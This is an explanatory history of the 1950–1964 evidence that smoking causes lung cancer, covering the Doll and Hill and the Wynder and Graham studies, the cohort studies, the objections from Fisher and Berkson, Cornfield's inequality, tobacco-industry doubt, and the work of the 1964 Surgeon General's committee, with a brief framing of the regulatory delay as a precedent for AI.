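# Smoking and lung cancer: the evidence from 1950 to 1964, the delay in regulation, and its use as a precedent for AI

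## The case-control studies of 1950

Researchers established between 1950 and 1964 that smoking is the main cause of lung cancer. They first asked hospital patients about their past smoking, then followed large groups of smokers and non-smokers for years. Strong regulation of cigarettes took decades more. People now cite that delay as a guide to how long other industries, including AI developers, might hold off regulation, so it matters what researchers knew and when.

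In England and Wales, doctors attributed 612 deaths to lung cancer in 1922 and 9,287 in 1947. Richard Doll, a physician, and Austin Bradford Hill, a professor of medical statistics, opened *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950) with this fifteenfold rise. Population growth and ageing explained little of it. Percy Stocks, a medical statistician, had allowed for both and still found that the male death rate rose from 1.1 per 100,000 in 1901–20 to 10.6 in 1936–9, and the female rate from 0.7 to 2.5.

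Some pathologists attributed the rise in deaths to better diagnosis, but Stocks pointed out that recorded deaths had risen as fast in country districts as in the cities with the best diagnostic facilities. Doll and Hill accepted that better diagnosis explained part of the rise but not all of it. The two main suspected causes were tobacco and air polluted by car exhaust, tarred roads, gasworks and coal fires. Cigarette smoking had increased greatly over the same half-century as some of these kinds of pollution, so the trends alone could not separate their effects. According to *Medicine and the Public*, a history of British policy on smoking, the cancer researcher Ernest Kennaway had already pointed to cigarettes, but his work had little influence because it rested on statistical correlations. In February 1947 the Medical Research Council, which funded British medical research, called the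 informal conference that led to Doll and Hill's study.

Two German studies had already compared the smoking habits of men who died of lung cancer with those of other men. In Cologne, F. H. Müller (1939) sent questionnaires to the relatives of 86 men who had died of the disease. Three of the men had been non-smokers and 56 heavy smokers, compared with 14 and 31 among 86 healthy men of similar age. At Jena, Schairer and Schöniger (1943) compared 93 men who had died of lung cancer with 270 living men, and found that 3% of the first group and 16% of the second were non-smokers. They had written to 195 families and 700 men, and a poor response can distort a comparison if smokers and non-smokers reply at different rates. Doll and Hill cited Müller but not Schairer and Schöniger.

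### Working backwards from the disease

In a case-control study, researchers start with people who have a disease (the cases), find similar people who do not (the controls), and ask both groups about their past. If smoking had no connection with lung cancer, the two groups should have smoked about equally, apart from differences due to chance or faults in the comparison.

A case-control study is quicker and needs fewer people than a study that follows people forward, because it can start with patients already in hospital with the disease. The American statistician Jerome Cornfield pointed out that 100,000 men over 40 would yield perhaps 50 to 75 new lung cancers in a year, so studies that follow people forward must cover large numbers, usually for several years. But the results of a case-control study depend on choosing the right controls and on what people remember, or choose to tell.

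According to Thun's *When truth is unwelcome* (2005), the largest American study began when Ernest Wynder, then a medical student, watched the autopsy of a man with lung cancer whose widow later said he had smoked two packs a day. Wynder had no training in statistics and had never heard of epidemiology. He started interviewing patients in New York in 1948 and then won the help of Evarts Graham, a distinguished chest surgeon in St Louis who smoked heavily and doubted that the study was worth doing.

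Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published their study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* on 27 May 1950. Of 605 men with lung cancer, 1.3% were non-smokers, defined as averaging less than one cigarette a day over the previous 20 years. Among male patients with other conditions, the figure was 14.6% after adjusting for age. Among the cancer patients, 51.2% smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, compared with 19.1% of the others. As a check, interviewers who did not know the diagnoses questioned 100 men with lung cancer and 186 with other chest diseases, and the difference remained.

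Three smaller American studies came out the same year. Robert Schrek and colleagues compared lung cancer patients with patients who had tumours elsewhere. Mills and Porter questioned the relatives of people who had died of respiratory cancer in Cincinnati and Detroit, and compared the answers with those of residents of Columbus, Ohio. Morton Levin and colleagues used smoking histories that a cancer hospital had taken before diagnosis.

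| Study | Non-smokers among men with lung cancer | Non-smokers among comparison men |
|---|---|---|
| Müller (1939) | 3.5% | 16.3% |
| Schairer and Schöniger (1943) | 3.2% | 15.9% |
| Schrek and colleagues (1950) | 14.6% | 23.9% |
| Mills and Porter (1950) | 7.2% | 30.5% |
| Levin and colleagues (1950) | 16.3% | 21.7% |
| Wynder and Graham (1950) | 1.3% | 14.6% |
| Doll and Hill (1950) | 0.3% | 4.2% |

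The studies defined a non-smoker differently, so the percentages are best compared within each row. Levin's design gave interviewers the least opportunity to bias the record, and it produced the smallest relative difference: non-smokers were only about a third more common among the comparison men than among the patients. This may mean that interviewer bias enlarged the difference in the other studies. But routine hospital histories were crude. Doll and Hill found one man recorded in his notes as a non-smoker who had smoked very heavily until a few years before. If such errors occur equally in both groups, they make the groups look more alike than they are.

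### Doll and Hill in London

*The Internationalisation of Tobacco Control, 1950–2010* records that Doll and Hill did not know of Wynder and Graham's study while they were doing their own. They asked 20 London hospitals to notify them of every patient admitted with cancer of the lung, stomach, colon or rectum. Between April 1948 and October 1949 the hospitals sent 2,370 names. Doll and Hill had decided beforehand to leave out anyone aged 75 or over, and they dropped 80 patients whose diagnosis had already changed. Of the remaining 2,140 patients, 408 were not interviewed, mostly because they had gone home, were too ill or had died, and none because they refused.

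Four almoners (hospital social workers) interviewed the patients. For each lung cancer patient, the almoner also interviewed a patient without cancer, of the same sex and five-year age group, in the same hospital at about the same time. If several patients qualified, she chose the first on the ward list whom the sister thought fit to talk. After checking every diagnosis they could against later hospital records, Doll and Hill had 709 lung cancer patients, 649 of them men, and 709 matched controls.

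Doll and Hill defined a smoker as anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for at least a year. This excluded the paper's example of a woman who smokes one cigarette a year, after her Christmas dinner. The almoners asked patients when they had started and stopped, how much they smoked before falling ill, the most they had ever smoked, whether they smoked pipes or cigarettes, and whether they inhaled. They repeated the questions with 50 controls six months or more later. The answers had changed, but Doll and Hill judged them reliable enough to show large differences between groups.

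By this definition nearly every man in the study was a smoker:

| Men | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer patients | 647 | 2 |
| Controls | 622 | 27 |

The odds of having smoked were 647 to 2 among the patients and 622 to 27 among the controls. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio:

(647 × 27) / (622 × 2) = 14.0

Doll and Hill did not calculate this figure. They reported that chance would produce so large a difference less than one time in a million. *Jerome Cornfield's Contributions to Epidemiology* credits Cornfield with developing the odds ratio as an estimate of relative risk, which is the rate of disease among smokers divided by the rate among non-smokers.

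A case-control study cannot measure the rate of disease among smokers or non-smokers, because the investigator decides how many healthy people to include. That choice does not affect the odds ratio. Interviewing ten times as many controls would multiply both the 622 smokers and the 27 non-smokers by ten, leaving the ratio unchanged. The odds ratio is also the same whether it compares the odds of smoking between the sick and the healthy or the odds of sickness between smokers and non-smokers. If a share p₁ of smokers and a share p₀ of non-smokers fall ill, the odds ratio equals the relative risk, p₁/p₀, multiplied by (1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁). For a rare disease, this multiplier is almost exactly 1. If 14 in 10,000 smokers and 1 in 10,000 non-smokers fall ill, the relative risk is 14 and the odds ratio is 14.02. If 70% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers fell ill, the relative risk would still be 14,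 but the odds ratio would be 44.

All this assumes that the controls smoked as much as the population the patients came from. Hospital controls probably smoked more, because some of them had heart disease or chronic lung disease, which later studies showed smoking also causes. This would make the odds ratio too low.

The odds ratio of 14 is imprecise because only two of the 649 male patients were non-smokers. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.5 to 122.2, according to *KEY (Case-Control Studies)*, a set of worked answers for students. If two more of the patients had been non-smokers, the ratio would have been 7. Doll and Hill's full inquiry, published in 1952, included hospitals in other cities and about twice as many patients (1,465, with an equal number of controls). Among the men, 0.5% of patients and 4.5% of controls were non-smokers, which implies an odds ratio of about 9. Parascandola,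 Weed and Dasgupta (2006), in *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, pooled the case-control studies available by 1964 and got a ratio of 5.43. So 14 was probably high as an average, but the later ratios are still well above 1.

### More smoking, more cancer

Doll and Hill also compared patients by the amount they smoked, a test that depends much less on the two non-smokers. The table gives the men's consumption just before their illness, with pipe tobacco converted into cigarettes. The odds ratios are calculated from the counts. The last column is Doll and Hill's own estimate, which covers both sexes at ages 45 to 74. To get it, they used the smoking habits of patients without lung cancer to estimate how many people in Greater London smoked each amount.

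| Cigarettes a day | Men with lung cancer | Control men | Odds ratio against non-smokers | Relative risk as Doll and Hill estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 27 | 1 | 1 |
| 1–4 | 33 | 55 | 8.1 | 6 |
| 5–14 | 250 | 293 | 11.5 | 19 |
| 15–24 | 196 | 190 | 13.9 | 26 |
| 25–49 | 136 | 71 | 25.9 | 49 |
| 50 or more | 32 | 13 | 33.2 | 65 |

Doll and Hill called the assumptions behind the last column speculative, and its exact values deserve little trust, but the rise in risk with the amount smoked does not depend on those assumptions. When non-smokers are excluded and men who smoked 25 or more a day are compared with men who smoked fewer than five, the odds ratio is still 3.3. The gradient also appeared when Doll and Hill used the most a patient had ever smoked, or a rough lifetime total. Pipe smokers seemed to run a smaller risk than cigarette smokers, even when they smoked the same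 amount of tobacco.

### Could the interviews have produced the result?

Much of the paper tests whether something other than smoking could explain its finding. For instance, more of the lung cancer patients than of the controls lived outside London, because people travelled to London for specialist treatment. But people in the country and in small towns smoked less than Londoners, so this difference would have weakened the association. The association also held in the district hospitals, where every patient in the comparison lived in Greater London.

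Doll and Hill found no evidence that their controls were unusually light smokers. Smoking did not differ significantly between patients with other cancers, respiratory disease, heart disease, digestive disease and all other illnesses. The patients the almoners chose as controls smoked about as much as those the hospitals had notified with illnesses other than lung cancer, which suggests that the almoners had not picked out light smokers. There was also no sign that patients exaggerated their smoking because they blamed it for their cough. Patients with other respiratory diseases had the same reason to exaggerate as those with lung cancer, but they reported no more smoking than the other groups.

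The most serious worry was bias among the interviewers, who were almoners. Doll and Hill had hoped to keep them from knowing where each patient's cancer was, but the almoners knew the site for all but 61 of the 1,732 cancer patients. An almoner who suspected cigarettes could have pressed the lung cancer patients harder about their smoking or rounded their answers up.

Wrong diagnoses made it possible to check whether the interviewers had been biased. The almoners had interviewed 209 patients in the belief that they had lung cancer, and doctors later found that they did not. (One hospital supplied 147 of them, because it notified every patient admitted for bronchoscopy, an examination of the airways.) If the almoners had exaggerated the smoking of patients they thought had lung cancer, they would have done so for these 209 too. But the 209 were recorded as smoking about as much as patients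 without lung cancer in general. At that group's rates, allowing for age and sex, about 21 of them would have smoked 25 or more a day and about 37 would have been non-smokers. The actual numbers were 16 and 35. Among patients who really had lung cancer, a quarter smoked 25 or more a day and only 3% were non-smokers. The almoners had believed that both groups had lung cancer, so it is hard to see how bias could have produced the difference between them.

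One of Doll and Hill's results did not fit the causal explanation. If smoke causes lung cancer, smokers who inhale should get the disease more often, but 61.6% of the smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, against 67.2% of the smokers among the controls. The difference disappeared when Doll and Hill compared the lung cancer patients with all the other patients, but inhaling still had no apparent effect. The interviewers did not think patients had misunderstood the question, so Doll and Hill accepted the finding and suggested waiting until someone knew the size of the smoke particles that carried the carcinogen. That size would determine where in the airways the carcinogen settled. The statistician Ronald Fisher later cited the result against the causal explanation. Four later case-control studies of men did find more inhalers among the cancer patients, though in one of them, by the French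 researchers Schwartz and Denoix, the difference nearly vanished among the heaviest smokers.

### What hospital interviews could not settle

Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was "a factor, and an important factor" in producing lung cancer. To get from association to cause, they had to rule out two other explanations. They could reject the first, that the disease led people to smoke, because the habit always came before the symptoms. The second was a confounder, a third factor that leads some people both to smoke and to develop cancer decades later. They wrote that they could not imagine one. That judgement was reasonable, but they had not tested it, and matching controls by age, sex and hospital could not rule out a cause that nobody had thought to ask about.

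Critics continued to object mainly to the comparison group. Korteweg (1956), in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, accepted that every study of this kind had implicated smoking but still thought the choice of people for comparison was open to serious objection. Doll and Hill also could not identify the carcinogen. The only candidate anyone had found in tobacco smoke was arsenic, possibly from insecticides sprayed on the crop. Lung cancer deaths had risen much faster than tobacco consumption over the previous 25 years, which Doll and Hill attributed to better diagnosis or to changes in how growers and manufacturers treated tobacco. A simpler explanation for at least part of the mismatch is the delay of decades between starting to smoke and falling ill. Jha (2020), in *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, describes that delay as a major source of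 confusion about smoking even now.

The design also gave no absolute risk, which was an immediate problem for doctors advising patients. The *British Medical Journal* printed an editorial, *Cigarettes and Cancer* (1950), in the same issue as the paper. It praised a "meticulously conducted inquiry" with "very serious implications", and judged smoking the most likely of the suspected causes. It asked whether a doctor should tell patients with smoker's cough to give up smoking, but offered no clear answer. It noted that most betel-nut chewers never get cancer of the mouth, and that there was "no evidence about the degree of risk which cigarette smokers take". The editorial also reported that heavy smokers might run fifty times the risk of non-smokers, but nobody could yet say with any confidence what the non-smokers' risk was.

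The editorial acknowledged another difficulty. Since "we are all either smokers or non-smokers", each group might think the other prejudiced. *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005) reports that 80% of British men smoked in 1950. Most doctors and scientists smoked too, and Thun says this is why they were no readier than the public to believe the result. Graham's senior associate, Thomas Burford, was smoking a cigarette when he declared that smoking did not cause lung cancer. Doll thought that smoking was so common that it had stopped looking like a threat. Its prevalence also made everyday experience misleading, because a doctor whose patients nearly all smoked would see many smokers without lung cancer.

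Prejudice was only part of the reason, because the method was also new to most doctors. Thun reports that the editors of the *Journal of the American Medical Association* had hesitated over Levin's paper because its design was unfamiliar and its data were preliminary. They agreed to print it only when Wynder and Graham's much larger study arrived with Graham's name on it. Little laboratory evidence supported the interviews, and Wynder's experiments with mice came later. Doll and Hill were themselves smokers when they began, and had expected tarred roads and exhaust fumes to be more likely causes. By 1950 they had changed their minds, and Doll was surprised at how few of their colleagues did the same. Most researchers found the studies provocative but not conclusive. The most direct way to test the findings was to record people's smoking and then wait to see who died, which Doll and Hill began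 to do with British doctors in 1951.

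## Cohort studies and the dispute over cause

Doll and Hill began a new study of British doctors because few people in authority had believed the findings from their hospital interviews. Doll (2000), in *Smoking and Lung Cancer*, recalled that most of the senior clinicians and cancer researchers advising the Ministry of Health doubted that smoking was the cause. They advised against publicising the findings for fear of scaring people. More interviews would have met the same objections, but a cohort study, in which researchers record people's habits first and then count who falls ill or dies, would avoid several of them.

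A cohort study records people's smoking while they are well, so a cancer diagnosis cannot lead them to exaggerate it or lead an interviewer to press them harder. Researchers do not have to find suitable controls, because the non-smokers in the cohort serve as the comparison. They also know how many people they are following and for how long, so they can calculate death rates directly, which the hospital studies could not do. They divide deaths by person-years, where one person-year is one person observed for one year.

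A cohort study covers only people who agree to take part. They also choose for themselves whether to smoke, so the design does not remove confounders. Much of the scientific dispute in the later 1950s was about who took part and what kind of people chose to smoke.

### The British Doctors Study

Hill suggested studying doctors because they might take an interest in the research and were easy to follow, since the law required an official register of everyone qualified to practise. After a pilot questionnaire to a random sample drew a good response, Doll and Hill sent the full questionnaire to 59,600 doctors at the end of October 1951, and 41,024 replied, according to *The British Doctors' Study (1951–2001)*. They followed the women separately because fewer women smoked and lung cancer was uncommon among them. The main study covered the 34,440 men who gave complete enough answers, about 69%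 of the male doctors then alive.

The short questionnaire asked each doctor whether he smoked, had smoked in the past, or had never smoked, by the same definition as in the hospital study. Smokers gave the age at which they had started and the amount they smoked, and ex-smokers also gave the age at which they had stopped. Doll and Hill did not ask about inhaling until the second questionnaire, in November 1957.

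The registrars-general, who keep the United Kingdom's records of deaths, sent the researchers details of every death they could identify as a doctor's. Doll and Peto (1976), in *Mortality in relation to smoking*, reported that only 103 of the men remained untraced after 20 years. The researchers relied on the death certificate for most causes of death. But a doctor who knew that his patient smoked might diagnose lung cancer more readily, so they asked for the evidence behind all 487 certificates that mentioned the disease. They sent doubtful cases to a chest specialist who did not know how much the patient had smoked, and accepted the diagnosis in 458 of the 487 cases.

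Doll and Hill had planned to wait five years, but published their first results in June 1954. In an interview in Cancer World (2017), Doll recalled that 37 of the doctors had died of lung cancer within two and a half years, none of them non-smokers. Non-smokers made up about 13% of the men aged 35 and over so, without adjusting for age, four or five of the 37 deaths would have been among non-smokers if smoking made no difference.

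The second report, in 1956, covered about four and a half years and 84 lung cancer deaths among men aged 35 and over. Burney (1959), in *Smoking and Lung Cancer*, a statement he published as US Surgeon General, gave its death rates after adjustment for age:

| Tobacco smoked a day | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men a year | Ratio to non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 1 |
| 1–14 grams | 47 | 6.7 |
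| 15–24 grams | 86 | 12.3 |
| 25 grams or more | 166 | 23.7 |

A cigarette contains about a gram of tobacco. These rates supplied the figure that the *British Medical Journal* had said in 1950 was missing: a heavy smoker in this group had about one chance in 600 of dying of lung cancer in a given year, and a non-smoker had about one in 14,000.

The ratios in the last column are less certain than they look. Only about 3,100 of the men aged 35 and over had never smoked, so a rate of 7 per 100,000 a year amounts to roughly one death over four and a half years. The heaviest smokers died of lung cancer at three and a half times the rate of the lightest, and that comparison does not depend on the figure for men who had never smoked.

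*Mortality in Relation to Smoking* (Doll and Hill, 1964) gave the ten-year results, by which time 4,597 of the men had died. Cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at about 20 times the rate of non-smokers. The paper linked smoking to seven causes of death in men, but reported no link with the causes that made up the other 61% of the death rate.

In June 2004, exactly 50 years after the study's first results, Doll and his colleagues reported that smokers lost about ten years of life. Smokers who stopped at 60 gained about three years, those who stopped at 50 gained six, those who stopped at 40 gained nine, and those who stopped at 30 gained ten, according to Cancer Research UK's *50 year tobacco study shows smokers lose a decade of life* (2004).

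### Hammond and Horn's American study

Cuyler Hammond, senior author on the American Cancer Society's study, told Doll that the society had undertaken it specifically to disprove the link between smoking and lung cancer. Between January and May 1952, volunteers in nine states each asked ten white men aged 50 to 69 to fill in a questionnaire. Hammond and his colleague Daniel Horn then followed 187,783 men until the end of October 1955. During those 44 months 11,870 of the men died, 448 of them of lung cancer.

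Among the 32,392 men who had never smoked, 15 died of lung cancer, an age-adjusted rate of 12.8 per 100,000 man-years. Among the 63,332 who had smoked only cigarettes, 249 died of it, a rate of 127.2. That is almost ten times the non-smokers' rate, and the comparison is based on many more non-smokers' deaths than the British figure. The rate also rose with consumption, from 95.2 among men smoking less than half a pack a day to 229.2 among those smoking one to two packs. Smokers had a far higher rate than non-smokers in both large cities and the countryside, so polluted city air could not account for the difference.

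Hammond and Horn also checked whether wrong diagnoses had produced the result. They separately counted deaths with well-established diagnoses, most of them confirmed under the microscope, and left out adenocarcinoma, a type of lung cancer that seemed less closely linked to smoking. The rates fell to 3.4 for men who had never smoked and 78.6 for those who smoked only cigarettes, so the ratio rose to 23. The lower rate is based on only four deaths, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but stricter diagnosis had not weakened the association.

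### Berkson's objections

Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic, thought that both cohorts might mislead because neither was a random sample. Suppose smoking is harmless, and the people invited to a study include 100 smokers and 100 non-smokers who are already fatally ill. If 60 of the sick smokers take part but only 20 of the sick non-smokers, the smokers in the study will at first seem to die at about three times the rate of the non-smokers. The worry was reasonable, because nearly a third of the British doctors had not sent back usable answers, and Hammond and Horn's volunteers had picked the men in their study.

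If this kind of bias explained the smokers' excess deaths, the excess should shrink each year, because the people who were ill at the start soon die and later deaths come increasingly from those who were well when they joined. In a third cohort, of US veterans with government life insurance, the ratio of smokers' to non-smokers' lung cancer deaths instead rose from 9.9 after three years to 12.0 after six. In Doll and Hill's study, the death rate rose with the amount smoked in each of the first four years. Hammond and Horn had also left out men who were ill when they joined. The committee that reviewed the evidence for the US Surgeon General in 1964 thought that non-response might produce an apparent ratio of 1.3 for deaths from all causes, far below the ratio of about ten for lung cancer.

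Berkson also objected that the cohort studies, which were set up to test a link with lung cancer, had found smokers dying more often from a wide range of diseases that nobody thought had the same cause as cancer. Lung cancer made up only 13.5% of the excess deaths among the cigarette smokers in Hammond and Horn's study, while coronary disease made up 52.1%. Berkson offered three possible explanations, which Burney quoted. The associations might come from biases in the data, non-smokers might be "biologically self-protective" people who resist disease of every kind, or smoking might speed up the "rate of living", so that a smoker's body was older than his actual age.

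All three explanations would lead one to expect smokers to do worse across the board, by roughly similar amounts. The actual differences were very uneven. When the 1964 committee combined seven cohorts, the smokers' death rate was 10.8 times the non-smokers' for lung cancer, 1.7 times for coronary disease and slightly below the non-smokers' for cancer of the intestines. The British doctors gave a similar answer after 20 years. Doll and Peto grouped together 18 conditions that showed no significant association with smoking and accounted for 3,192 deaths. The yearly death rate from these was 518 per 100,000 among lifelong non-smokers and 540 among men who had ever smoked. Men who were simply frailer, or biologically older, should have died of these conditions more often too. (One disease ran the other way: smokers died of Parkinsonism less often than non-smokers.)

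Tobacco smoke also contains many substances and reaches the blood as well as the lungs, so there was no reason to expect it to cause only one disease. Some of the associations probably had other explanations, as Berkson suspected. Smokers had higher death rates from cirrhosis and suicide, and Doll and Peto warned that drinking or personality might explain associations of this sort. But that is a reason to judge each disease separately, and lung cancer had by far the largest ratio.

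The "rate of living" was also a strange defence of cigarettes. If smoking made the body age faster, it would still be killing people.

### Fisher and the constitutional hypothesis

Ronald Fisher, a geneticist and one of the founders of modern statistics, raised an objection that longer follow-up could not answer. He had made his name partly by showing how to establish causes through randomised experiments, in which chance decides who receives a treatment, but smokers had not been assigned to smoke at random. Under the constitutional hypothesis, inherited traits might dispose some people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Smokers would then die of it more often even if cigarettes were harmless.

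Fisher concluded that "the genotype exercises a considerable influence on smoking" because identical twins resembled each other in their smoking habits more often than fraternal twins did. He then argued that groups with different genes could be expected to differ in how often they got cancer. He was probably right that genes affect smoking, but he had no evidence that the same genes caused lung cancer. The twin studies could not provide any, because they had compared smoking habits and not deaths. The natural test was to find identical twins of whom only one smoked and see which of them developed the disease, but in 1964 the Surgeon General's committee found that nobody had adequate cancer records for twins whose smoking habits were known.

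Fisher also emphasized Doll and Hill's finding that lung cancer patients were no more likely than controls to say they inhaled. Later hospital studies found that patients were more likely to say so, and Hammond's survey of smoking habits in a second, larger cohort also partly answered this objection. Almost 93% of the men who smoked cigarettes said they inhaled, while pipe and cigar smokers rarely did, and cigarette smokers had a higher risk of lung cancer. Asking cigarette smokers whether they inhaled was a crude way to measure how much smoke reached their lungs, especially when nearly all of them said yes.

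### How common would the hidden trait have to be?

In January 1959 Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues, including Hammond and Wynder, published a reply to the critics that remained influential after the dispute ended. They asked what properties a confounder would need to produce the whole association by itself.

Suppose that smoking has no effect on lung cancer, and that some trait both raises the risk and is more common among smokers. Let *s* be the share of smokers with the trait and *n* the share of non-smokers. People with the trait get lung cancer at rate *a*, and people without it at the lower rate *b*. The rate among smokers is then *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*, and the rate among non-smokers is *na* + (1 − *n*)*b*. The relative risk R that a researcher would observe is the first divided by the second:

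R = [*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*] / [*na* + (1 − *n*)*b*]

To compare R with *s*/*n*, multiply the non-smokers' rate by *s*, multiply the smokers' rate by *n*, and subtract the second product from the first. The terms containing *a* cancel:

*s*[*na* + (1 − *n*)*b*] − *n*[*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*] = *b*(*s* − *n*)

The right-hand side cannot be negative, because the trait is more common among smokers. So *s* times the non-smokers' rate is at least as large as *n* times the smokers' rate. Dividing both by *n* and by the non-smokers' rate gives the result:

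*s*/*n* ≥ R

To explain a relative risk of R on its own, a trait must be at least R times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. The committee's combined relative risk was 10.8, so a trait found in 10% of non-smokers would have to occur in at least 108% of smokers, which is impossible. No trait found in more than about 9.3% of non-smokers could therefore explain the risk on its own.

A rarer trait could still pass this test, but it would also have to multiply the risk of lung cancer by at least R, because the smokers' rate cannot be higher than *a* and the non-smokers' rate cannot be lower than *b*. Usually it would have to multiply the risk by much more. If a trait found in 5% of non-smokers multiplied the risk by 20, it could not produce a ratio of 10.8 even if every smoker had it. If it multiplied the risk by 50, about 74% of smokers would need to have it to produce that ratio.

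The same argument applies to the differences among smokers. The heaviest smokers in Doll and Hill's 1956 report had about 24 times the non-smokers' rate, so the trait would have to be at least 24 times as common among them as among non-smokers, and would have to become more common with each step up in daily consumption. C. O. S. B. Brooke, who had analysed lung cancer deaths in England, suggested that early changes in the lungs might create a desire to smoke. By the same argument, those changes would have to be at least 10.8 times as common among future smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody had found them.

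The inequality does not prove that smoking causes lung cancer. A trait with the right frequencies and a large enough effect remained logically possible, and a weaker one might have accounted for part of the excess. Cornfield and his colleagues turned a general doubt into a specific claim that Fisher's supporters could have tried to establish, but no one had found a trait that came close. The argument is much weaker for small ratios. For coronary disease, with a ratio of 1.7, a trait found in 10% of non-smokers would need to occur in only 17% of smokers, so the constitutional hypothesis was a more serious alternative there than for lung cancer.

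### Rising death rates and people who stopped

The Surgeon General's committee added evidence that was hard to explain by genetics. Among white men in the United States, the age-adjusted death rate from lung cancer rose from 3.8 per 100,000 in 1930 to 31.0 in 1956. Inherited traits do not change that fast, and the committee thought it almost inconceivable that they had changed in the same way in many countries at once. A supporter of Fisher could answer that something new in the environment had begun to harm people who carried long-standing genes. But that new factor would have to be something other than cigarettes that was closely linked to both smoking and lung cancer.

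Pipe and cigar smokers had raised rates of cancer of the mouth and larynx, but much less lung cancer than cigarette smokers. This pattern was also hard to explain by constitution alone. It would require one inherited make-up that disposed people to smoke cigarettes and to develop lung cancer, and another that disposed them to use tobacco of any kind and to develop cancer of the mouth or larynx.

Smokers who quit had lower death rates from lung cancer than those who continued. In Hammond and Horn's study, counting only deaths with well-established diagnoses, men who still smoked less than a pack a day died of lung cancer at a rate of 57.6 per 100,000, compared with 8.3 for men who had smoked that much but had stopped at least ten years earlier. For men who had smoked a pack or more, the corresponding rates were about 157 and 60.5. The genetic hypothesis had difficulty explaining these differences,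 because stopping does not change a person's genes. The committee acknowledged that people able to stop might differ genetically from those who could not. The hypothesis would then require another set of genes for ex-smokers, and it would still have to explain why their risk was lower the longer ago they had stopped.

Many of the British doctors gave up smoking after reading the findings. Between 1951 and 1971 the doctors' average consumption fell from 9.1 cigarettes a day to 3.6, or from 88% to 37% of the average for British men of the same ages. Doll and Peto found that lung cancer became relatively less common among the doctors as the study went on, while other cancers did not. This comparison covered the whole group, including the men who kept smoking, so a difference in constitution between quitters and other smokers could not have produced the relative decline in lung cancer.

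### Sincere doubt and paid doubt

Some of the early sceptics helped test the link between smoking and lung cancer. In 1949 Himsworth told Doll and Hill to check that their result was not peculiar to London, and they extended their study to four other cities. Hammond set out to refute the link but published evidence that supported it. Berkson named possible biases, and other researchers checked for them.

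By the summer of 1957 an American study group, set up by two government institutes and two medical charities, had concluded that the evidence established smoking as a cause of lung cancer "beyond reasonable doubt". The Medical Research Council had called direct cause and effect the most reasonable interpretation. In July Clarence Cook Little still questioned whether there was enough evidence for "a simple cause-and-effect explanation". He was speaking for the scientific advisory board of the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which the American cigarette companies funded.

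Little's case had some experimental support, because researchers had made animals inhale cigarette smoke and had failed to produce the usual human type of lung cancer. Burney accepted that these experiments were inconclusive and quoted one researcher who had tried for five years with mice, rats and hamsters. But the experiments did not outweigh the evidence from hundreds of thousands of people, and cigarette tar did cause cancer on the skin of laboratory animals. Little also argued against a position his opponents did not hold, since Cornfield and his colleagues wrote that no single cause accounted for all lung cancer.

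Fisher was a paid consultant to the Tobacco Manufacturers' Standing Committee, the British companies' research body. He had also worked on heredity for decades and might well have raised the constitutional hypothesis without being paid. The payment was a reason to check his argument carefully, but it could not show that the argument was wrong. Cornfield's inequality and the falling risk among people who stopped smoking were much better reasons to reject it.

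## The 1964 Surgeon General's report and the regulation that followed

Well before 1964, the US Public Health Service had accepted that smoking causes lung cancer. Its head, Surgeon General Leroy Burney, said in July 1957 that the evidence increasingly pointed to "excessive smoking" as one cause, and in November 1959 he called smoking the principal factor in the rise of the disease. He addressed doctors and health officials and made little attempt to reach the public. According to *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014), a later Surgeon General's review of the period, he told Congress in 1957 that the government should not mount a campaign or "put stickers on cigarettes". In Britain, the Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, reported in 1962 that cigarettes caused lung cancer and bronchitis, and recommended higher tobacco taxes and limits on advertising and on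 smoking in public places.

In June 1961 four American health organisations asked President Kennedy for a commission on smoking. His administration hesitated, and Luther Terry, Burney's successor, decided to start by having outside experts review the evidence. Parascandola and colleagues report that campaigners saw this as another delay. Terry announced the committee on 7 June 1962, a few months after the British report.

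### Choosing the committee

In July 1962 Terry met representatives of medical bodies, federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute, which lobbied for the cigarette companies. They listed more than 150 scientists and doctors as possible members of the committee. According to the *Introduction* to the committee's report, any organisation could strike off a name without giving a reason. Anyone who had taken a public position on smoking and health was ineligible. Terry chose ten members from the remaining names.

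These rules excluded many of the people who knew most about the subject, including Hammond and Wynder. The committee's ten members included one epidemiologist, Leonard Schuman, and one statistician, William Cochran. Donald Shopland, who joined the committee's staff soon after leaving school, told the Cancer History Project that many members smoked and that they spent their first two meetings working out what to do. He also recalled that Walter Burdette, a surgeon and geneticist, overemphasized inherited factors in his draft of the cancer chapter, and that Schuman took 30 days off work to redo it. This is one man's memory after 60 years, but if he is right, the report's most important chapter depended heavily on the committee's only epidemiologist.

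Under the selection rules, the industry could reject any member, so it could not easily dismiss the committee as anti-smoking campaigners. This advantage probably outweighed the lost expertise. The committee invited the cigarette companies to submit evidence, and it consulted 155 outside specialists, according to *Conduct of the Study*, the chapter on its working methods. The full committee met nine times between November 1962 and December 1963.

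### Patients, cohorts, airways and mice

The committee reviewed 29 case-control studies of lung cancer, which it called retrospective studies. It noted in the chapter on cancer that every study of men had found more heavy smokers among the patients than among the controls. The only inconsistent result came from a study of women, which found more non-smokers among the patients. Half of the women with lung cancer had not responded to that study.

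The seven prospective cohort studies covered 1,123,000 men, of whom 37,391 had died. To combine the studies, the committee calculated how many smokers would have died if they had had the non-smokers' death rates at each age. It then divided the total number of actual deaths across the studies by the total number of expected deaths. This gave the lung cancer ratio of 10.8 in *Summaries and Conclusions*, though the committee gave 10.4 elsewhere. The method gives more weight to studies with more deaths, but the conclusion did not depend on the weighting, because the ratios in the separate studies ranged from 4.9 to 20.2.

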